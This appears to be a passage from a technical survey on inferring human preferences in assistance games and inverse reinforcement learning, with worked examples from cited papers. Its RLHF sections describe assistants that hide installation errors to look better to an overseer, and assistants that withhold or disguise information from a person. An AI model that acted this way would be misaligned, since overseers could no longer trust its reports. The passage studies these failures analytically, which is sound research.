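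A robot that uses Bayes' rule with a fixed θ doesn't have the incentive that Armstrong describes. It expects its future belief, averaged over everything it might observe, to equal its present one, so it can't plan to shift its belief towards an easier goal. If its human model accounts for propaganda making people watch television whatever they wanted before, then the human watching television afterwards is no evidence about θ, and the robot gains nothing by causing it. The incentive arises only in a model where the human's goal depends on what the robot does.

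But the robot can still manipulate her by accident. If it doesn't know that an action affects people in this way, it may take that action for some other reason and then mistake the result for her goal. Armstrong suggests that the human could use her first move to signal which goal she endorses, if she knows the manipulation is coming and has a way to communicate her choice. A comment in *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences* makes a similar point about heroin. A robot that only infers values from behaviour may conclude that an addict likes the drug, whereas an addict cooperating with the robot would try to tell it what she really wants. That helps only if she can say it and the robot's model gives her words more weight than her habit.

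### Plans, knowledge and short records

Even without manipulation, ordinary observation can mislead the robot. Steinhardt and Evans discuss what happens when the robot is wrong about what people can do, what they know or what they are planning.

If the robot wrongly thinks that a person can take an action, it may conclude that she strongly prefers not to. Even deciding what counts as an action requires an assumption. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video in which someone attacks an airline pilot, who hits back by reflex. A system that labels the pilot's blow as an action treats it as evidence of what he values, and it can't check that label because the video doesn't show what went on in his mind.

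A robot makes similar errors when it overlooks what a person doesn't know. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a robot that assumes she knew its hours infers that she wanted a walk. Someone who takes an ineffective drug may believe it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want its side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference. Models in which people have only partial information can represent someone who doesn't know the café's hours. They fit less well when a person keeps forgetting her password, since people forget some strings of characters and not others. A robot without a better explanation might infer that she likes resetting her password.

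Adding the right bias to the model can fix a particular error. The robot inferred that Alice, the procrastinator, did not care about her task when its model of her allowed only for random noise. Steinhardt and Evans also tried a model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give extra weight to whatever is immediate. That model never assigned a high probability to her not caring, because the designers had guessed which bias to include.

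Long-term plans are hard to see in the data companies usually have, which are short records of many people rather than long records of a few. Steinhardt and Evans compare this to opinion polls that question different people each time. If a candidate's support rises by 2 points, 2 per cent of voters may have switched to her, or 6 per cent may have switched to her and 4 per cent away.

The same ambiguity affects goals. If 30 per cent of users are reading course notes on a given evening, everyone may be studying on 30 per cent of evenings to pass an exam, or 30 per cent of people may be reading notes every evening for pleasure. Following individuals for longer would separate these two cases, but online records are likely to include the reading and systematically omit the exam and the internship that followed.

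Sometimes a new situation reveals that an inferred goal is wrong. If a robot infers that the person with the 99 boring days enjoys boring tasks, it will wrongly predict that she will carry on with them when a shortcut to her goal appears. A designer could look for such situations and test the robot's predictions there.

This test fails for Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about his health or expects to relapse. "Bob values smoking" correctly predicts his behaviour across a wide range of imagined situations, but that doesn't mean an assistant should offer him cigarettes. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that even unlimited data of this kind would not lead a standard IRL algorithm to his values. One proposal is to give more weight to choices that people make after long reflection or expert advice, but Steinhardt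 and Evans consider turning this into a workable algorithm an unsolved problem. The proposal also requires a judgement, not derived from Bob's behaviour, about which of his choices express his values.

### Options she never considered

The robot was wrong only about which options the shopper who missed the cheap peanuts had in mind. She had no unusual bias or hidden plan. Freedman and colleagues classify such errors by whether the human considered the best option and by how the robot's assumed choice set relates to her real one. They leave out cases where she picks something outside the robot's set, because the robot would detect that immediately and could fall back on a safe policy.

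One study used simulated grids to test five classes of error a robot can make about a human's choice set, meaning the paths she could choose from. The human demonstrated the best path in her real choice set, and the robot had to infer from it how much she disliked lava and how much she minded each extra step. Regret here is the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew her real choice set, so it is negative when the mistaken robot earned more.

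| Class | Who considers the best option? | Robot's assumed set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Both | Smaller than hers | 0.04 |
| A2 | Both | Larger than hers | −0.04 |
| A3 | Both | Overlaps hers | −0.001 |
| B2 | Robot only | Larger than hers | 0.228 |
| B3 | Robot only | Overlaps hers | 2.059 |

There is no B1, because a set that lies inside hers can't contain an option that hers lacks.

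The results for A1 and A2 mirror each other because swapping the two sets turns one class into the other. More generally, Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is zero if the human would give the same demonstration with either set and each pairing of sets is as likely as its reverse. Under these conditions, if the robot loses 3 by assuming set X when the truth is Y, it gains 3 by assuming Y when the truth is X. The proof does not cover B2 and B3, in which the human misses the best option.

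In class B3, the path she demonstrates can be the worst in the robot's set. For example, she might see only two long routes through lava and take the one with slightly less lava. If every other route in the robot's set is shorter and has less lava, the robot concludes that she wants both a long walk and a lot of lava. This can't happen in B2 if she had at least two options that differed in value, because the robot's set then includes the worse route she turned down.

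Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards a large choice set, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. The advice is reasonable mainly because it reduces the chance of B3, since the gain in A2 is tiny compared with its spread (a standard deviation of 0.49 over 24 runs). The B3 average is also uncertain, because a single run with a regret of 24.7 accounts for about half of it.

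Assuming a large choice set can also cause errors. In the peanut error, which belongs to class B2, the robot assumed that the shopper had seen more than she had. Freedman and colleagues give a second example of this kind, in which the human considers only paths that end at the square marked "goal", because she takes the word to mean the end. The robot treats that square as one feature among several and also considers a path that avoids the lava and never reaches the goal. When she demonstrates a long route through lava to the goal, the robot infers badly wrong preferences, with a regret of 0.67. The other experiments used randomly chosen sets, so they don't show how often people's real blind spots fall into each class. The researchers propose that the robot could check unlikely combinations with the human, who might say that she hadn't noticed the other packet.

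### When no single goal is true

In most of these cases, the human has a goal that the robot fails to infer. But no reward function could have matched the circular preferences, and the same problem arises for someone who has no settled ranking.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies a person with incomplete preferences, meaning that for some pairs of options she neither prefers one nor finds them equally good. It represents her preferences with several utility functions. She prefers an option if it is better on all of them, and can't compare two options if the utilities conflict.

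Suppose a woman is forced to choose between two jobs. Job X beats job Y by 4 on pay but loses by 3 on closeness to her family. She might weigh the two concerns on the spot, giving weight w to pay and 1 − w to closeness. She then takes X when 4w is more than 3(1 − w), which means when w is above 3/7. If w varies from day to day around 1/2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, she picks X about 76 per cent of the time.

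To a robot that assumes a single utility, this looks like noise. Benavoli and colleagues show that her forced choices approximately follow

P(X over Y) = Φ( (tΔ₁ + (1 − t)Δ₂) / (τ · |Δ₁ − Δ₂|) ),

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are X's advantages on the two utilities, t is her average weight on the first, τ is the spread of that weight, and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. The apparent noise grows with the conflict between the utilities. If X were better by 0.5 on both counts, its average advantage would be the same 0.5 as before, but she would choose it every time. A Boltzmann-rational human with one utility and one β would choose X equally often in both situations, so a robot that saw both patterns could in principle tell that something was wrong with its model.

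The mistake affects whether the robot lets her decide. In Benavoli and colleagues' version of the off-switch game, a robot that is certain of her utility and thinks she chooses noisily never gains by deferring to her. Forced choices can therefore make a fully rational person look too unreliable to consult. Benavoli and colleagues would let her answer that she can't compare the options, and have the robot learn several utilities at once. With this change, deferring to a rational human is never worse than acting alone. In a simulated example, their method recovered the shape of two hidden utilities from 100 choices in which the person could keep both options. They add that the comparisons developers use to train language models usually don't let people answer that they can't compare the options.

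*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that this kind of repair only postpones the problem. It starts from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's claim that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If Berlin is right, the "true utility function" that the robot in an assistance game tries to estimate does not exist. The robot can represent uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not the possibility that she has none.

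Keeping several utilities answers that objection, and Spizzirri accepts it as an improvement. But the robot must eventually act, and if two options are each better in some respect, it has to weigh the utilities after all, choose arbitrarily or ask the human. He argues that asking every time does not scale, and that her answer would again show only what she chose, not what she ought to choose.

Benavoli and colleagues accept that their robot stays undecided and takes no action when the options are incomparable. They also expect it to defer to the human more often, because several utilities are harder to estimate than one, which leaves it more uncertain. Taking no action is sensible for the two jobs, where the person should choose for herself. It is less useful if one of the offers expires while she is asleep, because doing nothing then makes the choice for her. Spizzirri's argument doesn't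 show that the robot will often do harm, though. When one option is better on every count, the robot can act correctly without a common measure, and neither paper estimates how many everyday decisions are like that.

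## What if the human cannot see everything or holds false beliefs?

In a standard CIRL game, both players see the full state of the world. A real person sees only part of it and may be wrong about the rest, like the human who approved a house without seeing its hidden flaws. The robot can allow for this by assuming that she acts on her beliefs, even if they are false. The robot can then sometimes recover her goal, but in other cases it learns only that her actions are weaker evidence about the goal than they seemed.

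### Acting on a belief

Let b_H(s) be the probability that the human gives to state s, based on what she has seen. For a single choice, a Boltzmann-rational human then follows

P(a | b_H, θ) ∝ exp(β · Σ b_H(s) · Q(s, a; θ)),

where the sum runs over states. If she is certain of the true state, this is the earlier Boltzmann formula.

Suppose she wants either bread or tomatoes, which are in separate closed cupboards. The robot has swapped them, so the bread is now on the left. Opening the cupboard with the food she wants is worth 1, opening the other is worth 0, and β is 3. The robot initially considers both goals equally likely, and then she opens the left cupboard.

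| What the robot assumes | Chance she opens left if she wants bread | Chance she opens left if she wants tomatoes | Belief that she wants tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knows where everything is | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| She is 90% sure the tomatoes are on the left | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Either of these, with equal probability | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The same action is evidence for opposite goals in the first two rows. In the last row, the robot doesn't know whether she saw the swap, so it learns almost nothing from her choice.

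Her next move can reveal which food she wants. Suppose she looks at the bread, closes the door and opens the right cupboard. She now knows where both foods are, so this is strong evidence that she wants tomatoes. The robot in the last row becomes 95 per cent sure that she does, and 91 per cent sure that she hadn't seen the swap. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives the general form of this calculation, in which an observer infers a person's goal together with the history of her beliefs.

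### False beliefs about what actions do

A person can also see everything and still be wrong about how the world responds to her. If she presses a button thinking it moves her character left, but it moves the character down, a robot that assumes she knows the controls will infer that she wants to go down.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, tried to infer such beliefs from behaviour. They used the maximum causal entropy model with one change, which was to replace the true transition probabilities T with the ones the person believes in, T_H:

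Q_soft(s, a) = Σ T_H(s′ | s, a) · (R(s, a, s′) + γ · V_soft(s′)).

Their algorithm is given her actions on tasks with known rewards and searches for the T_H that makes those actions most likely. It needs more than one such task, because if she is always heading for the same square, a T_H in which every button leads straight to that square explains whatever she presses. With several targets, the same T_H must fit her behaviour on all of them. The algorithm can then use the estimated T_H to infer what she wants in a new task.

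In a simulated seven-by-seven grid, the user didn't know that her four buttons were scrambled. Standard IRL, which assumed she knew the controls, failed to learn her reward function. When IRL used the estimated T_H instead, it learned an accurate reward function. In another simulation, the user steered an object as if it had no inertia and kept overshooting the target, and the algorithm correctly recovered that belief.

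Reddy and colleagues then tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. People often crashed, apparently because they underestimated gravity, and the algorithm found that a slower version of the game explained their actions better than the real one. The researchers used this slower version to build an assistant that infers where the player expects the craft to go next, then fires whichever thruster takes it there under the real physics.

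Each person played 45 rounds with the assistant and 45 without. They landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often with the assistant. Agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

The study shows that the assistant helped, but not that the method recovers what real people want, since only the simulation tested that. Nobody knew what the players truly believed about the physics. The assisted craft also flew 30 per cent more slowly on average, which may have made it easier to land even if the method estimated the players' beliefs poorly.

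### Rewarding what looks good

A false belief about an outcome does more damage when the human is judging the robot's work, because the robot can then gain from causing the belief. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but people approved because it looked like a grasp.

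Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed this problem for RLHF. Their human compares two observations, o and o′, by the total reward she believes lies behind each:

P(o preferred) = logistic(β · (believed reward of o − believed reward of o′)).

The standard RLHF algorithm assumes that the human sees everything, so it treats the reward she believes she is getting as the real one. With unlimited comparisons, it trains the assistant to do whatever looks best to her.

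In one of their examples, an assistant can install a software package and discard any error messages, and the human sees only the log. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 6, a failure with an error message −4, and a failure without one −6, because it is harder to fix. Doing nothing is worth 0. If the log is empty, the human thinks it equally likely that the assistant did nothing and that it hid a failure, so the expected value she assigns to an empty log is −3.

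| What the assistant does | Real average value | How it looks to her |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and discards errors | 0 | 1.5 |
| Leaves the package alone | 0 | −3 |

RLHF trains this assistant to discard errors. For RLHF to train it to show them instead, the human would have to be more than two-thirds sure that an empty log meant a hidden failure.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The assistant looks better to the human than it would under the best policy, and she overestimates its results more. In the opposite failure, which they call overjustification, she underestimates the assistant less than she would under the best policy, but the assistant achieves less. Their example is a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work she did and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

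They prove that at least one of these failures occurs whenever RLHF replaces a truly optimal policy that doesn't look best with one that looks best but isn't optimal. The proof assumes that the state determines exactly what the human sees. The reason is simple arithmetic, because on average

how good a policy looks = its real value + her overestimates − her underestimates.

The new policy looks better and is worth less, so her overestimates must have grown or her underestimates shrunk.

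Making the human more suspicious does not always help. Suppose that another installation succeeds 90 per cent of the time and leaves no message when it does. A success is worth 6, or 5 if the assistant also produces a long log that the human has to read. Failing or doing nothing is worth 0. The best policy is to install without the log, which is worth 5.4 on average.

If she believes with probability p that silence means success, she values silence at 6p. Doing nothing always produces silence, so it looks at least as good to her as a quiet installation, which sometimes ends in an error message. She values the long log at 4.5. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to do nothing when p is above 0.75 and to write long logs when p is below 0.75, and no value of p leads it to install quietly. Lang and colleagues' simulated assistant did the same, skipping the installation when p was 0.9 and writing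 long logs when it was 0.1.

### What a correct model of her view leaves open

The designer could instead tell the robot what the human believes when she sees each log. The robot would then treat her approval as a judgement of what she thinks happened. Lang and colleagues show that even then, the robot may not be able to identify her goal.

In the first installation example, the robot would learn that an empty log looks worth −3 to her and that she considers its two explanations equally likely. So the values of doing nothing and of hiding a failure must average −3. The true values, 0 and −6, fit, but so do −10 and 4. Under the second pair, hiding errors is the best policy, worth 5 on average, and no number of further comparisons would provide evidence against this conclusion.

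The designer could add the assumption that hiding a failure never makes it better. This rules out values of −10 and 4 and removes the incentive to hide errors. But values of 4 and −10 still fit, and they would lead the assistant to leave the package alone. In Lang and colleagues' version, her comparisons also can't distinguish a success where error messages were discarded from one where none were, so a robot with a correct model of her view may still learn to discard them.

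The ambiguity is the set of changes to the values of outcomes that would leave all her choices the same. Their version of the quiet installation has no ambiguity, because the value of a whole course of behaviour has to be the sum of the rewards for its separate states, and no such sum could produce the one trade-off that her comparisons do not determine. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a sufficiently small error in the robot's model of her beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values.

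In four simulated tests, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the version that modelled the human's beliefs found it three times. That version failed once because some ambiguity remained. Ambiguity also remained in one of the tests where it succeeded, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck. The simulated human followed the assumed belief model exactly, so the tests don't show how well a designer could specify a real person's beliefs.

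### Why a helpful robot might hide things

The assistant in the RLHF examples gains from hiding errors because it is rewarded for how its work looks. In an assistance game, it shares the human's real reward. Emmons and colleagues show that this can give it a reason to reveal errors. Suppose an installation succeeds half the time, and the human then decides whether to run an experiment. The experiment is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it. With a log, she runs it only after a success, for an average of 0.5. The optimal assistant therefore turns logging on.

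But an assistant that shares the human's goal can also have reasons to hide information from her. Emmons and colleagues say that an action interferes with her observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and give her more information.

One reason is that the assistant knows something it can't tell her. Suppose she asks for a list of available versions of a package, and only the assistant knows which will work with her other software. If it can't send her a message, it does best to remove the incompatible versions from the list. Emmons and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies avoids such interference if the assistant has no private information, or if it can send her messages freely. They expect the problem to persist in practice, because real messages take time to read and she may misunderstand them.

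Whether the shorter list hides anything from her depends on what she knows about the assistant. If she knows that it removes only incompatible versions, she learns more from the shorter list than she would from the full one. For this reason, Emmons and colleagues also define interference for whole policies, and they prove that every game has an optimal pair of policies without this kind of interference.

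The assistant may also hide information to learn what she wants. Suppose she is choosing between two computers and cares a lot about whether a machine specialises in graphics processing, but only slightly about the brand of its ordinary processor. If neither machine specialises in graphics, her choice reveals only her slight preference about the brand. The assistant can learn about her strong preference, which it needs to know for later decisions, by making one machine look as if it specialises in graphics.

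An optimal human could avoid this by using her choice as a code, for example by choosing machine 1 to signal that she prefers graphics machines. Emmons and colleagues find this implausible, because she and the assistant would have had to agree on the code. If she simply takes the machine she likes better, the assistant's best response is to disguise one of the machines. It has no reason to do this if the two can talk to each other.

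The last reason is that the assistant expects her to make mistakes. In their example, she must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual gives the exact values, while a summary says only which setting is better, so she values that one at 4. The assistant knows nothing that isn't in the manual, and a perfectly rational human would do equally well with either. For a Boltzmann-rational human, the average results are:

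| Assumed β | Full manual | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.71 | 3.52 |
| 1 | 3.86 | 3.93 |
| Perfect | 4.00 | 4.00 |

At β = 1, someone who has read the manual picks the wrong setting 27 per cent of the time when only 1 is at stake, because the options seem close. If she reads the summary instead, she always thinks 4 is at stake and errs only 2 per cent of the time. She makes slightly more errors when 7 is at stake, but the loss from these is smaller than the gain from making fewer errors when 1 is at stake. At β = 0.5, the loss is larger than the gain, so the assistant should show her the manual.

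In the manual example, the result comes entirely from the Boltzmann assumption that people err more when less is at stake. Emmons and colleagues suggest that a long manual is easier to misread, but their calculation doesn't include its length. They prove that for every positive β there is some game in which the best assistant hides information because the human errs in this way. The proof doesn't show how common such games are, and in the manual example a modest error in β reverses the right decision.

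They also simulated a shopping game with five products, each worth the sum of two qualities. The human sees one quality of every product. The assistant sees the other quality of some products and can hide products from her. When the assistant knew the second quality of two products and she chose almost at random (β = 0.01), its best strategy was to hide four of the five, which made the choice for her. As her choices became less random (higher β), hiding that many began to lower the reward because it wasted what she knew. When the assistant had no private information, hiding any product lowered the reward.

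A robot that underestimates her in this game could keep making the same mistake. If it shows her only one product, she takes it regardless of her preferences or how rational she is, so her choice gives the robot no evidence about either.

### When modelling her beliefs recovers the goal

Lang and colleagues assume the human assigns a probability to everything that might have happened, which is unrealistic in a complex task. Lang and Forré instead describe her beliefs with a short list of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or contains a security vulnerability. Each feature has a value to her, and she rates a piece of code by adding up the values of the features she thinks it has, each weighted by how strongly it is present.

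In one example, the human reviews four pieces of code and misses a vulnerability in one of them. Suppose validity is worth 3 to her and a vulnerability −5 (these values are invented). Her ratings of the other three pieces show what validity is worth to her. She thinks the vulnerable piece is valid and has no vulnerability, so she rates it 3.

- A robot that assumes she saw the vulnerability concludes that vulnerabilities are worth 0 to her.
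- A robot that knows she missed it learns nothing about their value, and her ratings are even compatible with a goal that rewards them.
- If she also reviews a valid piece of code in which she does notice a vulnerability, she rates it −2. The robot that knows what she noticed can now work out that a vulnerability is worth −5.

The extra review works even though she still misreads the other piece. Lang and Forré prove that her ratings determine the value of every outcome if the robot can write each outcome's true features as a weighted sum of the features she believes are present across all her observations. She can be wrong about many individual cases, as long as the robot knows what she believed and her beliefs vary enough to separate the features that matter.

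The condition also shows what would resolve the ambiguity about empty logs. Her ratings could not determine separate values for doing nothing and hiding a failure because she always considered the two equally likely. If she also rated some empty logs for which she thought a hidden failure was 90 per cent likely, perhaps because she saw the installation start, she would give them −5.4. The only values that fit both ratings are 0 for doing nothing and −6 for hiding a failure.

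The robot does not need to know the human's beliefs exactly. Lang and Forré show that a broader belief model is enough if it covers the true one, meaning that it can represent every combination of goal and ratings that the true one allows. A covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one, but if it leaves none, the robot infers the right values.

To build one, they suggest using a large AI model's internal representations as the features. This would work if a linear map could translate those representations into the features she cares about, both for what really happened and for what she believes happened. They offer this as a preliminary proposal and report no experiments.

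Their theory also assumes that the robot has her exact rating of every observation. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) instead works with limited data. The learner has to infer the hidden states, using an imperfect model of how the world changes, before it can learn from comparisons. The paper derives how many comparisons the learner needs for a given accuracy of the inferred states, and how errors in those states carry over into the learned reward.

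Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved a guarantee for repeated assistance games in which the human observes the hidden state in every round, so it does not cover a reviewer who misses a vulnerability.

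## How much error in the human model can the inference tolerate?

Every human model leaves something out, but whether the robot can tolerate an error depends more on the kind of error than on its size. A badly wrong β need not change which plan the robot infers a person prefers, but a slightly wrong discount factor can. Researchers disagree about how much worst cases like the second matter in practice.

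### What a correct model leaves open

Even with a correct human model and unlimited data, several reward functions can fit the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which ones. Three kinds of change to a reward function matter here:

- positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number;
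- potential shaping, which gives each state a number Φ and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′;
- redistribution, which moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward.

Suppose a person can buy a sandwich, worth 1, or chop vegetables for one step and then eat soup, worth 2. Let Φ be 100 once the vegetables are ready and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9. Chopping then earns 90 and eating the soup earns −98, but the whole plan has the same value as before.

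| Reward function | Chopping | Eating soup | Value of soup plan, γ = 0.9 | Value of soup plan, γ = 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 2 | 1.80 | 1.82 |
| Shaped | 90 | −98 | 1.80 | 0.82 |

At γ = 0.9, the human behaves the same way under both reward functions. If she is Boltzmann-rational or follows the maximum causal entropy model, and the robot knows β, her behaviour determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution. Neither changes how the reward function ranks policies, so the robot can safely use any reward that fits her behaviour, as long as the environment stays the same. If the robot doesn't know β, it can't determine the reward's scale either, but scaling doesn't affect the ranking.

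Adding a constant to the reward at every step is a form of potential shaping if the task never ends. The constant mattered in the earlier grid example because that task ended at the goal.

The optimality model leaves more of a person's preferences undetermined. If someone always picks fruit over cake and crisps, the robot learns that fruit is her favourite but not whether she prefers cake to crisps.

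The remaining ambiguity matters when the robot uses the reward in a new environment. In the last column of the table, where the discount factor is 0.01 higher, soup is still the better choice under the plain reward, but the sandwich is now better under the shaped one.

Redistribution causes similar trouble when the transitions change. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example with a slippery floor, where each attempted move goes straight ahead or along one of the two forward diagonals, each with probability 1/3. One reward function gives 1 for any move to the right and −1 for any move to the left. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each right-hand diagonal, with the signs reversed on the left. On the slippery floor, trying to go right earns 1 on average under both, and trying to go left earns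 −1. On a dry floor, every move goes straight, so the first reward function favours going right and the second favours going left.

Skalse and Abate prove that the rewards that fit a person's behaviour in one environment include some that rank policies in opposite, or nearly opposite, orders in another. This holds for any change in the transitions, and for any change in the discount factor if actions affect what happens next.

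Extra knowledge can remove the ambiguity. The robot can identify the reward exactly if it knows a policy that earns zero on average in every state, a condition from van der Laan and others that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. If the person in the soup example can also wait, and the robot knows that waiting earns 0, the robot can rule out the shaped reward, because that reward would make waiting beside the chopped vegetables worth −10.

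### When one human model can stand in for another

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked when a robot with the wrong human model still learns an acceptable reward. They treat a human model as a function that turns a reward into a policy. The robot assumes model f, but the person actually follows model g. With unlimited data, the robot finds a reward that would produce her behaviour under f. They call f robust to g if:

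- every reward the robot could find this way is equivalent to the person's true reward;
- f can explain every policy that g could produce;
- f would also lead to an equivalent reward if it were correct;
- f and g are different.

"Equivalent" can mean that two rewards have the same best policies, or that they rank all policies in the same order. The second is stricter, and it matters when the robot can't carry out the best policy. Skalse and Abate found exact conditions for the three standard models:

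| Robot assumes | It learns the right best policies if the person | It learns the right ranking if the person |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | fits the model exactly | cannot guarantee this, even if she fits the model |
| Boltzmann rationality | takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | is Boltzmann-rational with any β |
| Maximum causal entropy | acts like a maximum-entropy person whose reward has the same best policies | follows the same model with any β |

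Suppose a person prefers fruit to cake but absent-mindedly takes cake one day in twenty. The optimality model in this analysis is based only on which actions she takes, not how often, so the robot concludes that she likes fruit and cake equally.

A robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality correctly infers her favourite whenever she takes fruit more than half the time, even if her mistakes don't follow the Boltzmann model.

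A robot that assumes the wrong β can identify the best choice in each situation and still misjudge which choice matters more. Suppose a person prefers fruit to cake by 1 at breakfast and soup to a sandwich by 2 at lunch, but chooses more carefully at breakfast, with a β of 3 instead of 1. A robot that assumes β = 1 at both meals infers advantages of 3 and 2. It knows the best choice at each meal, but if it has time to prepare only one of them properly, it picks breakfast, even though lunch matters more to her.

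The maximum causal entropy model can lead a robot to infer the wrong preference even when the person is Boltzmann-rational. Suppose she can take fruit from the table or open a cupboard containing three equally good cakes. She prefers cake by 0.5 and β is 1, so she opens the cupboard 62 per cent of the time. A robot using the maximum causal entropy model expects someone with no preference to open it 75 per cent of the time, because three of the four snacks are inside. Since she opens it less often, the robot infers that she prefers fruit by 0.6.

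### A wrong β compared with a wrong discount factor

A wrong β can be harmless because it only rescales the inferred reward, but the robot's list of possible rewards must include the rescaled one. The robot also needs the right scale if it has to weigh the human's gain against the burden of interrupting her.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the effect of a wrong β in a maximum-entropy setting. The person's behaviour falls short of what the robot's model treats as best by at most an amount proportional to the square of the relative error in β, so doubling a small error can quadruple the bound.

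In 2023, Skalse and Abate proved that if shaping the reward leaves behaviour unchanged in a model, that model can't tolerate any error in the discount factor, unless actions have no effect on what happens next. Likewise, a model in which redistributing the reward leaves behaviour unchanged can't tolerate any error in the transition function. Both results apply to all three standard models. But they require the inferred reward to have exactly the same optimal policies as the true reward, and Skalse and Abate thought a nearly correct discount factor would presumably give a similar reward.

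Skalse and Abate's 2024 work on sensitivity showed that a small error in the human model need not produce a small error in the inferred reward. To measure how wrong a reward is, they first remove the differences that don't affect the ranking of policies. They replace each reward function with the smallest one that differs from it only by shaping and redistribution, then scale that function to length 1. The distance between two rewards is half the straight-line distance between their scaled versions.

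A distance of 0 means the two rewards rank policies identically, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. If a person values fruit at 2, cake at 1 and crisps at 0, and the robot swaps the values of cake and crisps, the distance is 0.5. Orthogonal rewards are about 0.71 apart by the paper's formula, although the paper describes 0.5 as nearly orthogonal. A small distance guarantees that optimising the wrong reward loses only a small share of the gap between the best and worst policies.

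Under this measure, the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models tolerate exactly those errors that are equivalent to a small change in the person's reward. They do not tolerate a wrong discount factor. However close it is to the correct one, the inferred reward can be at least 0.5 from the true reward.

The soup example shows why. Suppose the person's discount factor is 0.9 and the robot assumes 0.91. She behaves the same way under the plain reward and the shaped one, so the robot infers the same reward either way. But at 0.91 one reward favours soup and the other favours the sandwich, so the robot's answer must be wrong for at least one of them. Strong shaping in opposite directions gives two rewards that are almost 1 apart at 0.91, so the inferred reward must be at least about 0.5 from one of them. Errors in the transitions have the same effect, even when confined to one action in one state.

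Small errors in the predicted behaviour can also be serious. With β = 1, a person who prefers fruit by 0.01 takes it 50.25 per cent of the time, and one who prefers cake by 0.01 takes fruit 49.75 per cent. A model that is off by half a percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred preference. Requiring rewards to have a certain size doesn't solve this, because almost all of that size could come from shaping, which doesn't affect the person's choices. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous human model, meaning one in which small changes in reward produce small changes in behaviour, is robust to every small error of this kind.

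These are worst-case results, and a single bad pair of rewards can break the guarantee. In the soup example, such a pair would belong to someone who loves chopping vegetables and hates the soup almost exactly as much. With a discount error of 0.01, Φ must exceed 82 to change the choice, and with an error of 0.001 it must exceed 802. If the robot knew that no single reward was larger than 10, an error of 0.01 could shift the value of the soup plan by only about 0.11, which is too little to change the choice.

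Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set of possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, but the set must still include the true reward. In one of their examples, only a single transition earns any reward. A wrong discount factor does no harm there, but only because discounting no longer affects which policy is best.

### A bound on the error

Hong and colleagues also begin with a case where a small error in the human model causes a large error in the inference. Suppose a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ determines which end she likes. The robot sees her pick 1 and infers that θ is close to 1. Her θ is actually close to 0, but people with such a θ greatly overvalue a tiny interval around 1. The narrower the interval, the smaller the divergence between her behaviour and the robot's model, yet the error in θ stays as large as it can be.

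Hong and colleagues prove that for any task with continuous actions, any human model and any set of observations, there is a possible human whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but for whom the squared error in the inferred θ is more than half the largest possible. Her behaviour can be this close for every state and every θ, and each observed action can be the one she was most likely to take. They consider such a person unlikely, because her bias has to coincide with the exact actions the robot happens to observe.

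They then rule out such cases with an assumption called strong log-concavity. For every action, the logarithm of its probability, plotted against θ, must curve downwards by at least some amount c everywhere. So once an action becomes less likely as θ increases, it can't become more likely again. If this is true of both the person and the model, and one θ fits the data best, then

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence of the model from the person.

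The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from earlier, measured at the true θ and averaged over the states the person visits.

We can apply the bound to the snack robot. Let θ be how much more the person values fruit than cake, on a scale from −1 to 1, with a true value of 1. With unlimited data, only the robot's model has to satisfy the assumption, and for the Boltzmann model with β = 1, c is about 0.197. When cake is at eye level and she takes it 60 per cent of the time, the divergence is 0.24, so the bound on the squared error is 2.4. The robot infers θ = −0.41, which gives a squared error of 2.0.

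The bound holds, but the robot still picks the wrong snack. To guarantee the right one, the squared error must stay below 1, which the bound ensures if she takes cake no more than about 47 per cent of the time. So the bound is useful only when the human model is accurate enough for the decision the robot has to make.

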